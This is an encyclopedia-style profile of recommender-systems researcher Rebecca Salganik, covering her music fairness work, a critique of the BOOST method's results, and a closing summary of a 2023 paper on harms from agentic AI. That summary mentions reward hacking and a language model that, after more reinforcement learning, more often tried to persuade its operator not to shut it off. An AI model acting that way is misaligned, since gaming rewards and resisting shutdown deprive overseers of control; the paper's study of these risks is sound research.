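# Rebecca Salganik: fairness research in recommender systems, from Mila to the University of Rochester

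## Rebecca Salganik's path from music to fairness research

Rebecca Salganik is a computer scientist and classically trained singer who studies recommender systems, the software that chooses which songs, films, products or other items to show a user. Most of her work concerns music streaming. She asks why services keep suggesting songs that are already popular, how this harms lesser-known musicians and curious listeners, and how engineers could change it. She is a doctoral student at the University of Rochester in New York State, and her career is still short. Her page in an online bibliography of computer scientists, *Rebecca Salganik*, lists at least five papers between 2022 and 2024. Most of the public information about her work comes from those papers, one newer paper, a long podcast interview and a few university web pages.

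### Education, posts and collaborators

Salganik earned a classical degree in voice and composition at McGill University in Montreal, where she also began taking computer science classes. She was working as a songwriter at the time. In *Music Playlist Recommendations*, an October 2025 episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, she told host Kyle Polich that recommender systems had become gatekeepers for how people make, hear and sell music, and that she first studied them to help her own songs get discovered. She came to believe that many of the problems she had met as a songwriter were by-products of how engineers design these systems. This led her to research recommendation, and then fairness.

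She then completed an M.Sc. at the Université de Montréal and Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute, with a thesis on fairness-aware music recommendation. The biography accompanying the interview gives no year for either degree. Her earliest listed paper, from 2022, concerns individual fairness (explained below) in graph neural networks, models that learn from networks of linked items, such as playlists and the songs in them. Her main collaborators in Montreal were Fernando Diaz, of Google and Mila, and Golnoosh Farnadi, of HEC Montréal, the Université de Montréal and Mila. *Fairness Through Domain Awareness* (Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi, 2023) introduced BOOST, a method for reducing music recommenders' bias toward popular songs. Mila's directory page, *Rebecca Salganik*, now lists her as an alumna. The page includes that paper and a second one, written with a much larger group,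 on harms from increasingly agentic algorithmic systems.

Salganik's next project came from a research visit to the National University of Singapore. *LARP* (Salganik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that suggests songs to extend a playlist, and notes that she did most of her work on it during the visit. Her Singapore co-authors were Yunshan Ma, Tat-Seng Chua and Xiaohao Liu, who shared first authorship with her. The dates of the visit are not public, but most of it probably came before her doctorate began. The paper appeared online in June 2024, and the page of her Rochester research group, KANG Lab, dates her doctorate from August 2024, although the paper already gives her a Rochester address.

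At Rochester she has had two supervisors, Jian Kang and Anson Kahng (the published interview transcript misspells both names). Kang, who runs the lab, works on machine learning with graphs. According to his University of Rochester faculty page, Kahng joined the university in July 2022 and works on computational social choice, the mathematical study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. He has applied it to participatory budgeting and to liquid democracy, in which voters may pass their vote to someone else. In the interview, Salganik named computational social choice as one of her more recent interests.

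It is unclear whether Kang still supervises her. *MusicSem* (Salganik, Tu and colleagues, February 2026), a paper on a dataset of listeners' descriptions of music, lists Salganik and Kahng at Rochester and Kang at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI's page *Jian Kang* confirms that he is an assistant professor there. In May 2026, his personal page still listed his Rochester post and carried a notice that he was not recruiting new students at Rochester. Neither page mentions his current students. Ma, who is also an author of *MusicSem*, has moved to Singapore Management University.

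Salganik has also held research positions at Pinterest, Pandora, Lyft and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Her Data Skeptic biography doesn't give their dates or duties, so it is unclear how much they shaped her academic work. She organises DEFirst, a reading group that began with fairness in information retrieval (the field that covers search and recommendation) and has since expanded to other ways of representing data. Its invited talks are on YouTube.

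### How a recommender chooses songs

In her interview, Salganik describes a streaming service as doing most of its work long before anybody presses "next". Engineers train a model that gives every song in the catalogue an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the song's position in a space. In LARP, the list has 256 numbers. Songs that the model treats as similar lie close together. To make a suggestion, the system looks up the positions of the songs already in the playlist and returns their nearest neighbours, perhaps five, ten or twenty of them. This last step is easy. Salganik thinks building the space is the hard part, because the choice of what counts as "close" largely determines what listeners will hear next.

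Engineers can judge how similar songs are by their content, such as sound, key or tempo, or by listening data alone, an approach known as collaborative filtering. If a user puts three songs in the same playlist, for example, the system counts that as a sign that the three are alike. Most commercial services combine the two approaches. Salganik considers how to combine them, and what information to feed in, the core research problem in music recommendation.

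Recommender systems that learn from listening data tend to favour songs that already have many interactions, a problem known as popularity bias. A hit appears in many playlists, so the system has plenty of evidence about where it belongs and whom to recommend it to. An obscure song has little such evidence, so the system rarely recommends it, and it gains few new plays and stays obscure. Salganik treats this as an economic issue. Musicians earn money when people listen to them, and the algorithm's recommendations can determine whether an independent artist with a small audience makes another record. Researchers use the term producer fairness for how a system distributes exposure among the people who make the items.

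The cold-start problem is the extreme case. A newly uploaded song is in nobody's playlist, so collaborative filtering has no data on it and the system must rely on content. The same problem arises with new listeners, and in online shops with new customers and products. LARP is Salganik's attempt to make the content side good enough to support recommendations on its own.

Listeners can also lose out. The system usually gives each user a single embedding of the same length, so someone who plays chart pop all day is described with as many numbers as someone who moves between jazz, metal and Brazilian folk. Salganik pointed to recent findings that systems represent people with varied tastes less well, which she called multi-interest bias. This matters for her larger argument because the listeners whom the system describes worst are plausibly the ones most willing to try an unknown artist.

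### Three definitions of fairness

In ordinary life, fairness is a vague, personal experience. Salganik told Data Skeptic that to use it in machine learning, researchers have to restate it in terms of variables and functions so that they can compare a system's outputs. She described three ways to do this, which require different information.

Group fairness is the best-known type of fairness, and it borrows from anti-discrimination law. Researchers split people by a protected attribute, such as race, gender or socioeconomic background, and measure the difference in outcomes between the protected group and everyone else. This requires demographic labels. In music, they might compare how often a service recommends women and men.

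Individual fairness, the kind she works on most, requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly. A common formal version uses no group labels. It requires that *D(i, j)* ≤ *L* · *d(i, j)* for every pair of individuals, where *d(i, j)* is the distance between the two individuals, *D(i, j)* is the distance between their outcomes, and *L* is a fixed constant. The closer two individuals are, the less their outcomes may differ.

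A decision is counterfactually fair if the outcome would have stayed the same had a biasing attribute been different. Salganik's example was a system that ranks job candidates. Some applicants are no less able than others but faced barriers that kept them from gaining the same qualifications. Comparing qualifications directly would carry the effect of those barriers into the ranking. A counterfactual method tries to remove that effect by modeling how the variables influence one another, which first requires a defensible account of what causes what.

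Salganik gave two reasons for preferring individual fairness. First, it matches how people experience unfairness, which is by seeing someone much like themselves get a result they wanted but did not get. Second, recommender systems already rely on similarity, which is the main thing individual fairness requires. The second reason seems stronger for music, where the "individuals" are often songs, which cannot experience unfairness as their writers can.

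The definition's weakness is that it depends on where the similarity measure comes from. If engineers take it from listening data, a hit and an unknown song that sound almost identical will count as dissimilar because different numbers of people have played them, and a system that ranks the unknown song far below the hit will pass the test. Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi avoid this in BOOST by taking similarity from the music itself. Salganik and colleagues argue that most earlier remedies for popularity bias ignored the subject matter of the items, which makes sense where information about items is scarce but wastes a lot of useful information in music, where it is plentiful.

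### Discovery, accuracy and online shopping

Salganik told Data Skeptic that fairness is a tool for her and that the overarching question is how to help listeners discover music that is new to them. She thinks the field's standard measurements work against discovery.

In the usual laboratory test, researchers take a playlist that a real person made, hide the last ten or twenty songs, have the system suggest songs to fill the gap, and count how many suggestions match the hidden songs. The score measures how well a system predicts choices that people have already made, so a song that the playlist's owner had never heard but would have loved counts as a miss. Because people choose songs partly from what recommenders have shown them, the hidden songs are also likely to favour popular music, and a system can score higher by sharing that bias. Salganik's objection to the test is sound, but a replacement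 is hard to find in a university, where researchers have old data and no live audience. She and her co-authors used the same test to evaluate LARP.

Salganik also thinks that treating e-commerce as the gold standard for recommender systems is hurting research on creative work. Polich had recalled an Amazon engineer saying, apparently as a joke, that the ideal homepage would show one product, which the visitor would buy at once. Salganik replied that someone shopping for toilet paper does not want the system to suggest plungers. In music, a bad recommendation wastes perhaps thirty seconds rather than money. Listeners also want variety, and their taste expands to include what friends play them. She said it can take 45 listens to "get" a song. A recommendation that the listener dislikes at first may therefore be a good one, but a standard based on immediate purchases can't account for that.

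Salganik said that lots of users feel stuck with the same few suggestions and that some are leaving streaming platforms over it, but she offered no figures. She also granted that many people want to press play and hear pop, and that the past decade's systems serve them very well. She therefore wants systems that can shift between the two kinds of listening rather than push obscure music on everyone. Even one person may need both, accepting anything in pop but having exact demands in jazz. She proposes doing this through conversation. The listener says what they like about a song, the system searches on that basis, and the listener corrects it. MusicSem supplies some of the language that such a system would need.

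### The discoverability framework

A year before the interview, Salganik had worked on discovery from a cultural policy perspective with Valdy Wiratama, Adelaida Afilipoaie and Heritiana Ranaivoson, three researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They did the work under a European Union contract on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content, and presented it in October 2024 at a workshop on music recommender systems in Bari, Italy. In *Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era*, Salganik, Wiratama and colleagues (2024) observe that policy scholars, ethnographers, interface designers and computer scientists all study discovery but use different vocabularies. They propose a shared vocabulary, the Discovery Ecosystem, which has six linked parts.

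| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | Conditions that shape whether people set out to discover anything | Age, income, technological literacy, public support for digitising music |
| Presentations | How an app or site displays content | A song's position in a playlist |
| Facilitators | The people and algorithms that select content | Human curators whose choices guide an algorithm |
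| Interpreters | The ways a platform reads user behaviour | Treating skips, likes and clicks as signs of taste |
| Experiences | How users perceive their own discovery | Active or passive listening; trust in an algorithm, or a sense of betrayal |
| Ripples | Wider cultural consequences | Effects on the diversity of artists and languages, and on artists' self-image |

Most of Salganik's technical work belongs under Facilitators. The framework shows the limits of that work, because a better selection algorithm changes only one part of a loop. The interface displays what the algorithm selects, a song's position on the screen affects whether people play it, and the platform treats those plays as evidence of taste when making the next selection. As an example of the loop countering bias, the paper cites a simulation by Ferraro and colleagues in which repeated use of a recommender corrected for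 gender bias raised the representation of female artists among a broad group of listeners.

Salganik and her colleagues are also more careful in the paper about what a skip means than she was in the interview. Asked how a company might test a recommender, she told Polich that a song abandoned after fifteen seconds was definitely the wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with her remark about 45 listens. In the paper, they write that a skip doesn't necessarily mean the song is outside the listener's taste, and that sorting music into likes and dislikes can steer algorithms away from helping people explore. If they are right, live tests on a streaming platform would share part of the problem she finds in laboratory scores.

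The framework has a central gap as a basis for policy. The paper defines discoverability as the likelihood of someone interacting with an item, and counts returning to something already known as a possible discovery. By that definition, the most discoverable song on a platform is its biggest hit. A regulator who wanted to help minority-language or independent music would need a further measure that separates new encounters from familiar ones and specifies whose music should benefit. The framework's six parts show where to look for such a measure, but the paper is a conceptual survey with no experiment or metric of its own, and it leaves finer distinctions to later work.

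## Reducing popularity bias in music recommendation

BOOST evaluates songs by how they sound rather than by who has played them. It was developed from REDRESS, an individual fairness method that Yushun Dong, Jian Kang (later Salganik's doctoral supervisor) and two colleagues published in 2021. Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi first tried REDRESS on social networks, then adapted it for music and added a correction for popularity.

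### Testing REDRESS on sampled networks

For each item, REDRESS ranks all the other items twice, first by how similar their original features are to that item's, then by how close their learned embeddings are to its embedding. The embeddings count as individually fair if the two rankings agree.

Dong and colleagues had used a graph convolutional network (GCN), which holds the entire graph in memory during training, and a streaming catalogue is too big for that. In *Analyzing the Effect of Sampling in GNNs on Individual Fairness*, Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi (2022) replaced the GCN with GraphSAGE, a model that learns from small random samples of each item's neighbours. They compared the two models at predicting missing links in BlogCatalog and Flickr, social-network datasets with 5,196 and 7,575 nodes. In the table, an accuracy (AUC) of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. The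 fairness score, also out of 100, measures how well each item's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space match the ranking by features.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without REDRESS | Accuracy with REDRESS | Fairness without REDRESS | Fairness with REDRESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog, GCN | 86.75 | 64.15 | 16.60 | 19.64 |
| BlogCatalog, GraphSAGE | 90.86 | 71.27 | 29.95 | 52.02 |
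| Flickr, GCN | 86.16 | 63.31 | 16.72 | 20.38 |
| Flickr, GraphSAGE | 85.80 | 64.09 | 30.24 | 41.51 |

GraphSAGE was fairer without REDRESS than the GCN was with it, and adding REDRESS made it much fairer still. But REDRESS lowered both models' accuracy by around 20 points, roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers gave fairness and accuracy equal weight throughout and left tuning to later work, so a better setting might have reduced accuracy less.

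They also found that sampling fewer neighbours gave fairer results, with a fairness score of 58.04 for five neighbours per layer and 46.29 for 35. They explain this by saying that the features that matter for fairness vary across a network, and that small samples pick up this local detail. The cause may be simpler. GraphSAGE averages an item's own features with those of its sampled neighbours, so the item contributes a sixth of the average with five neighbours and a thirty-sixth with 35. Smaller samples therefore keep each embedding closer to the item's own features, which raises the fairness score. Accuracy also varied erratically across these runs and fell to 46.24 with ten neighbours, which is worse than guessing, so the training may have been unstable.

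### Songs and playlists as a graph

Neither dataset contained music. Later in 2022, Salganik, Diaz and Farnadi outlined how to apply the method to playlists in *Exposure Fairness in Music Recommendation*, a poster at a Women in Machine Learning workshop. The poster's abstract contains no results. The full version, *Fairness Through Domain Awareness*, appeared as a preprint in August 2023 and at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in 2024. The figures below come from the preprint.

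The researchers used two public datasets. The Million Playlist Dataset, which Spotify released in 2018, contains user-made playlists. The researchers used 11,100 of them, containing 183,408 songs. The Last.fm dataset records what 10,267 users listened to, across 890,568 songs. It is noisier because it includes songs that people clicked on but may not have finished or enjoyed. Both datasets lacked information about the music itself, so the researchers added genres, album art, song titles and nine Spotify audio scores, including tempo, energy, loudness and danceability.

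They then treated the data as a graph whose nodes are songs and playlists, with a link between each playlist and every song it contains. For Last.fm, users replace playlists. They learned the embeddings with PinSage, a recommender developed at Pinterest and closely related to GraphSAGE. PinSage takes random walks from a song along the links, selects the neighbours it reaches most often, and combines their features with the song's own.

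This puts less popular songs at a disadvantage. A song in a thousand playlists has many neighbours, so the odd choices of individual listeners average out, but the placement of a song in only one playlist depends entirely on that playlist. If somebody adds a quiet folk ballad to a workout mix, PinSage may place it among workout songs, far from a famous ballad that sounds almost the same.

PinSage produces embeddings only for songs, so the researchers represented each playlist by averaging the embeddings of a few of its songs. They then recommended the 100 songs closest to that average. They tested the system on playlists left out of its training data to simulate new users joining a service.

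### The REDRESS loss and the BOOST formula

Training a model means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model makes worse mistakes. The total loss here has two parts:

*L*total = *L*utility + *γ* · *L*fairness

The utility loss falls as the model gets better at predicting which songs share a playlist, and the fairness loss falls as the embeddings match the audio more closely. The constant *γ* sets the weight given to fairness.

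To calculate the fairness loss, REDRESS takes a song and asks which of two other songs is more similar to it. The nine audio scores supply the correct answer: 1 if the first candidate sounds closer, 0 if the second does, and 0.5 for a tie. The embeddings supply a prediction. If *a* and *b* are the learned similarities of the two candidates to the original song, the predicted probability that the first is closer is

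*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*a* − *b*)))

where *α* is a positive constant. When the correct answer is 1, the loss is −ln *p*, which is large if the model was confidently wrong. The full loss adds this up over every possible set of three songs, which for the playlist data means about six quadrillion comparisons. This is why the earlier work on sampling mattered.

REDRESS does not account for popularity, so it helps obscure songs only when they happen to sound like something popular. BOOST is meant to go further by increasing the penalty for misplacing songs that differ in popularity. The researchers count how many playlists contain each song, take the base-10 logarithm, and divide the results into ten bins, numbered 0 to 9. The logarithm makes the step from 10 playlists to 100 equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. BOOST then adds the gap between two songs' bins, |bin(*i*) − bin(*j*)|, to their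 learned similarity before calculating the loss.

An example shows a problem with this formula. Suppose song A is a hit in bin 8, song B is an obscure song in bin 2 that sounds very much like A, and song C is another hit in bin 8 that sounds quite different. B should be rated closer to A than C is, but the model has the usual popularity bias and gives B a similarity to A of 0.3 and C a similarity of 0.7. With *α* set to 1, the calculation is as follows.

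| | REDRESS | BOOST as printed (gap added) | Gap subtracted instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A and B | 0.3 | 6.3 | −5.7 |
| Score for A and C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Predicted probability that B is closer | 0.40 | 0.996 | 0.002 |
| Loss | 0.91 | 0.004 | 6.40 |

BOOST should penalize this mistake more heavily than REDRESS does, but the formula as printed nearly removes the penalty. It adds six to the similarity of A and B, as if the model had already placed them close together, so training barely moves them. If B sounded unlike A, the same addition would produce a loss of 5.60, and training would push the obscure song further from the hit even though the embeddings already had the order right. Subtracting the gap gives the behaviour that Salganik and colleagues describe in their text.

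Bin gaps can also outweigh similarity. They can reach 9, while similarity runs from −1 to 1, so two songs' similarities can differ by at most 2. Once the gaps differ by more than two bins, no change to the embeddings can make up the difference. A smaller *α* would weaken this effect but not reverse it. The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed formula, in which case the results below would stand and the error would be in the write-up. As written, the formula doesn't explain why BOOST would help obscure songs.

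### The duplicate-song test

The researchers first checked whether their methods made embeddings less dependent on popularity. They copied each of the 100 most popular songs in the playlist data, keeping its features the same but linking the copy to only one randomly chosen playlist. This simulated the song before it became popular. A system without popularity bias should give each copy the same embedding as the original.

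They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and measured the distance between the centres of the originals and the copies. The distance was 0.172 for PinSage. ZeroSum, a group fairness method that keeps the model from scoring popular and unpopular items too differently, lowered it to 0.143. MACR, which uses counterfactual reasoning to remove the influence of popularity, lowered it to 0.055. REDRESS and BOOST had the smallest distances.

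The test isolates popularity, since nothing else about the songs changes. But it favours REDRESS and BOOST, which train on the features that the copies share. It also compares the centres of two groups rather than each song with its own copy, so the centres could coincide while individual pairs stayed far apart. A useless model that put every song at the same point would get a perfect score. The result is good evidence that popularity distorts PinSage's embeddings, but weaker evidence that the corrected embeddings are good for recommendation.

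### Accuracy and exposure for obscure songs

The main experiment measured recall@100 and long-tail share. Recall@100 is the share of a playlist's hidden songs that appear among the 100 recommendations. Long-tail share is the proportion of recommended songs that come from the long tail, the large majority of songs, which have few interactions each. Besides ZeroSum and MACR, the comparison included LightGCN, the recommender on which the researchers ran both, and xQuAD, which reorders a finished list of recommendations to make it more diverse. "Song features" means recommending by raw features alone, without learning from playlists.

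| Method | Recall@100, playlists | Long-tail share, playlists | Recall@100, Last.fm | Long-tail share, Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song features | 0.041 | 0.588 | 0.033 | 0.486 |
| LightGCN | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| PinSage | 0.068 | 0.476 | 0.064 | 0.437 |
| ZeroSum | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| xQuAD | 0.064 | 0.226 | 0.055 | 0.212 |
| MACR | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
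| REDRESS | 0.045 | 0.504 | 0.038 | 0.451 |
| BOOST | 0.020 | 0.522 | 0.005 | 0.498 |

In the abstracts of both the preprint and the conference version, Salganik and colleagues say that their approach beats existing fairness methods both on performance and on recommending lesser-known music. The preprint's recall figures contradict this for BOOST, which has the lowest recall of any method on the playlist data and the second lowest, above only ZeroSum, on Last.fm. If a playlist had 50 hidden songs, PinSage would find three or four and BOOST would find one. The claim is more defensible for REDRESS, which has higher recall than ZeroSum and MACR on both datasets, although its lead over ZeroSum on the playlist data is narrow. REDRESS still has lower recall than xQuAD.

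REDRESS and BOOST recommend far more long-tail music than the other fairness methods, but most of that lead comes from PinSage, the recommender they started from. PinSage already had a long-tail share of 0.476 on the playlist data without any correction, while ZeroSum and MACR started from LightGCN, which recommended almost no long-tail songs. A fairer comparison would have run every method on the same recommender. Compared with PinSage alone, BOOST raises the long-tail share by about five percentage points on playlists and six on Last.fm.

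On the playlist data, raw song features beat BOOST on both recall and long-tail share, even though they require no training on playlists. BOOST is better on coverage, which measures how many different songs appear across all the recommendations. Coverage matters for musicians because a system could achieve a high long-tail share by recommending the same few obscure songs to everybody. BOOST's recommendations included only 3.7% of long-tail songs, though this was more than the 3.2% for PinSage and 2.2% for raw features.

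Salganik and colleagues reply that recall is the wrong test. As Salganik later explained on Data Skeptic, it counts good songs that the listener had never heard as mistakes. They expect the penalty to be worse on Last.fm, where the listening data leans towards popular music. The objection is reasonable, but it can't easily explain a drop this large. On the playlist data, BOOST recommends only about five more long-tail songs in every hundred than PinSage, yet it finds 71% fewer of the hidden songs. It must also be replacing many popular songs with other popular ones, and many obscure songs with other obscure ones. Some of those replacements may be excellent, but obscurity doesn't explain why they score badly.

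The researchers defend BOOST with two other measures. The first, artist recall, gives credit for recommending the right artist even if the song is different. On the playlist data it barely changes, from 0.139 with PinSage to 0.137 with BOOST, which supports their view that the recommendations stay close to the listener's taste, although REDRESS raises it to 0.162. On Last.fm, however, BOOST cuts artist recall from 0.077 to 0.029. The second measure is how similar the recommended songs sound to one another, and BOOST scores highest on both datasets. Since the fairness loss trains the model to group songs by sound, this mostly confirms that the training worked.

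Salganik and colleagues conclude that BOOST removes the most bias and REDRESS strikes the best balance. On these numbers, REDRESS looks like the better choice for a real service. On playlists, it loses about a third of PinSage's recall, a substantial loss for three more long-tail songs per hundred, but BOOST loses more than two thirds for five more such songs.

Other research suggests that the trade-off is common but avoidable. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) compared three recommendation models and found that the most accurate was also the most biased towards popular music. It found no evidence of popularity bias in recommendations from Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube. That result isn't conclusive because the study used a simulated user, but it is a reason not to assume that commercial services behave like laboratory models.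 Mila's page *Armin Moradi* describes a later model that improved the average rank of long-tail items by 27% across four datasets while raising a standard accuracy score by 2%.

The audio scores may also be biased. Spotify doesn't disclose how it calculates them, and the researchers warn that they could not check whether the scores misrepresent non-Western music. They also expect that most listeners in their data were North American or European. If the scores describe some traditions badly, a method that relies on them to represent how songs sound will carry the error into its recommendations.

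### Studies with listeners

Finding out whether people would enjoy the songs that recall counts as mistakes requires asking listeners. In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) gave 40 Spotify users three lists of 25 recommended songs and asked them to pick five from each for their own playlists. One list came from an ordinary recommender. Another used Calibrated Popularity, a method that matched the mix of popular and obscure songs to the user's own taste. The third used FA*IR, a method that reserved most places for obscure songs. The ordinary list contained no long-tail songs, while the FA*IR list averaged 81%.

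Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the lists. Participants found the FA*IR songs less familiar, which made the recommendations seem lower in quality but also gave people a stronger sense of discovering music, the best predictor of satisfaction. This supports Salganik's belief that a recommender can promote far more obscure music without putting listeners off.

The study is weaker support for BOOST. FA*IR chose from 5,000 songs that an ordinary recommender had already selected for that user, so even its obscure choices had some connection to the user's taste. BOOST changes the embeddings themselves and has no such safeguard. The participants were also unusually open to obscure music. By the researchers' definition, none was a mainstream listener, although a fifth of users in the underlying dataset were. All had been asked to explore, which is different from putting music on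 in the background. With only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in satisfaction. Ungruh and colleagues suggest testing newer methods that aim at discovery, and cite the BOOST preprint as an example.

Larger tests have produced similar results. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) ran a live experiment with film recommendations, described in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, and found that they could reduce popularity bias while keeping users interested and engaged. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) cautions that such experiments often last only a few weeks, which makes effects on long-term satisfaction hard to predict. This is a serious limitation if, as Salganik argues, some songs take dozens of listens to appreciate.

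It is less clear how obscure the recommendations should be. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) found that listeners exploring a kind of music that is new to them tend to start with its more popular songs. A listener curious about Brazilian folk may therefore do better with a well-known Brazilian folk song than with one that almost nobody has played, yet the well-known song would count as a failure under BOOST's long-tail share.

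Two studies looked at what happens when listeners can see or control these choices. For *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025) built a prototype with settings for popularity, artist gender, nationality and genre diversity. In 42 sessions with Dutch participants, the settings substantially improved how fair the system seemed and how much control people felt they had. For *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people as they chose playlists. Information about fairness made participants reflect on their choices, but they chose by musical taste, sometimes against values they had expressed, so listeners who say they want to support lesser-known artists may still not pick their songs.

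A control for how popular the recommended music is would suit Salganik's aim of serving both mainstream and adventurous listeners, but BOOST is poorly suited to providing one. Its fairness weight, *γ*, is fixed during training, so each setting would need its own trained model. Methods that reorder a finished list, such as FA*IR and xQuAD, can change the balance with each request.

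## The 2023 paper on harms from increasingly agentic systems

Salganik's time at Mila also led to *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper about machine-learning systems that pursue goals with less and less human direction, and the damage they could do to society. Alan Chan led the work, and Salganik is the second of 22 authors. The paper appeared in June 2023 at FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

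The paper connects fairness research and AI safety, two fields that have often worked separately. Fairness researchers mostly study harms that algorithms already cause, such as biased decisions in health care or policing. Popularity bias in music is a milder example. AI safety researchers have tended to worry about future systems that people might fail to control. Chan, Salganik and colleagues present those worries to fairness researchers as familiar questions about who gains power and who answers for the results. They expect newer systems to repeat existing harms and add new ones, often at the expense of marginalised groups.

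The acknowledgements name funders and readers, including Salganik's collaborator Fernando Diaz, but do not list each author's contributions. Salganik may not have written the passages on recommender systems, since two other authors, Micah Carroll and David Krueger, had already published on the risk discussed there. The paper's forecasts are joint positions, and Salganik has made no known public statement of her own on AI agents or catastrophic risk. Her 2025 Data Skeptic interview covers neither.

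### Four characteristics that raise agency

Philosophers and computer scientists have long disagreed about what counts as an agent. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four characteristics that tend to increase it, particularly in combination. The table illustrates these characteristics with two imaginary music recommenders, which are not from the paper. One suggests songs to a human playlist editor. The other plays songs automatically and uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. Its reward is the total time a listener spends on the service over a year.

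| Characteristic | Meaning | Editor's tool | Automatic player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how | Engineers define what makes songs similar, and the tool finds the closest ones | Engineers define only the reward, and the system works out which songs earn it |
| Directness of impact | Its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation | An editor approves every song | Songs play without anybody checking them |
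| Goal-directedness | It acts as if pursuing a particular objective | It ranks songs by similarity and gets no feedback on what happens next | It keeps changing its choices to increase listening time |
| Long-term planning | It makes decisions that depend on one another over time | Each suggestion stands alone | It may choose today's song for its effect on next month's listening |

Both recommenders could use the same embeddings, but they differ in what the company tells the system to maximise and whether a person checks the output. Agency in this sense therefore depends on the deployment as well as the model. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning.

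### The case for anticipating harm

Researchers usually audit an algorithm after its release, when it may already have hurt people. Chan and colleagues wanted work to start earlier because they expected companies to keep building and deploying increasingly agentic systems. Much of their evidence of technical progress came from games. DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, and Cicero had played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language, at human level. Outside games, Google was using reinforcement learning to control data centre cooling, and AutoGPT was chaining calls to a language model to complete tasks on a user's computer.

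Salganik and her co-authors thought money would be a strong incentive to keep building more agentic systems, which need less human labour and can search for solutions their designers would never have considered. Military rivalry and scientific prestige were further incentives, and in early 2023 regulation did little to limit either. Agency could also emerge without anybody building it in. For instance, researchers had found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved a language model's reasoning, which is useful for longer tasks.

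Chan and colleagues considered several objections. They accepted that AI researchers have a history of overoptimism and that the language models of the time were bad at planning. They claimed only that scaling up existing methods would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems, not that systems far more agentic than the prototypes of early 2023 would arrive soon. In response to the objection that unreliable products might put buyers off, they said they thought hype and investment would outweigh the failures. They also rejected the charge of techno-determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course whatever society does. They argued that people can campaign against a use of AI while also studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails.

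The forecast has held up well, and now looks too cautious about timing. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 agentic systems available in 2024, about half of them first deployed in the second half of that year.

### Harms to society

Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic if it is embedded throughout society and delayed if it appears well after its cause. Many small decisions can add up to harms of both kinds. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

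Salganik and her co-authors worry more about recommenders that plan over long periods than about ordinary ones. A system that maximises engagement can raise its score by learning what a user likes, but also by changing the user's preferences or beliefs. The paper cites earlier studies that found an incentive to change users in this way, and describes measuring the effect in real services as an open problem. Salganik hopes recommenders can broaden listeners' taste, but a system able to do that could also narrow it.

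Collective disempowerment, in which communities lose the ability to govern themselves, is a larger and more speculative harm. Governments and companies might gradually hand important decisions, such as setting taxes, to software. Each handover might look harmless, but people could end up unable to find out why the system made its choices. Chan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that political authority loses legitimacy when people cannot understand its decisions. Power could also become concentrated in the "coding elite", Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade's term for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control widely used algorithms. Larger models need more computing power, which favours big companies. Both outcomes could occur together if a few companies owned systems that even they could not explain.

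The paper also warns of harms that nobody has identified yet and points to two likely sources. One is reward hacking, when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system learned to score points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. The other is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching some further goal. Money is an example because it helps with almost anything. The authors cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a desire for wealth or to try to persuade its operator not to shut it off. They add that expressing a desire is different from acting on it.

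### Proposed safeguards

Some of the paper's proposals extend familiar tools from fairness research. Researchers could run small experiments and simulations before a system's release, and developers could document what the system seems to be optimising for. Chan and colleagues point out that a problem found in such a test is a reason to investigate further, but that passing the test does not show the system is safe. They also suggest scenario planning, forecasting and new ways to measure agency.

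Their regulatory proposals go further. Governments could track and limit the computing power developers use, which would slow the growth of agency but create serious privacy risks. A regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration could examine algorithms before allowing their use. Society could also bar systems above a set threshold of agency from sensitive areas such as energy, finance or criminal justice.

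The threshold would be hard to apply because the four characteristics have no common scale. The paper gives no way to compare, for example, a system that plans months ahead but needs approval for each step with one that acts instantly and unsupervised. It acknowledges part of this problem by calling for better measurements, but does not solve it.

### Responsibility for agentic software

Chan and colleagues use the word "agentic" to stress that machine-learning systems are not fully under human control. They say that recognising a system's agency does not remove or shift human responsibility for the harm it does. These positions are compatible, just as dog owners are responsible if their dog bites someone, even though they cannot control everything it does.

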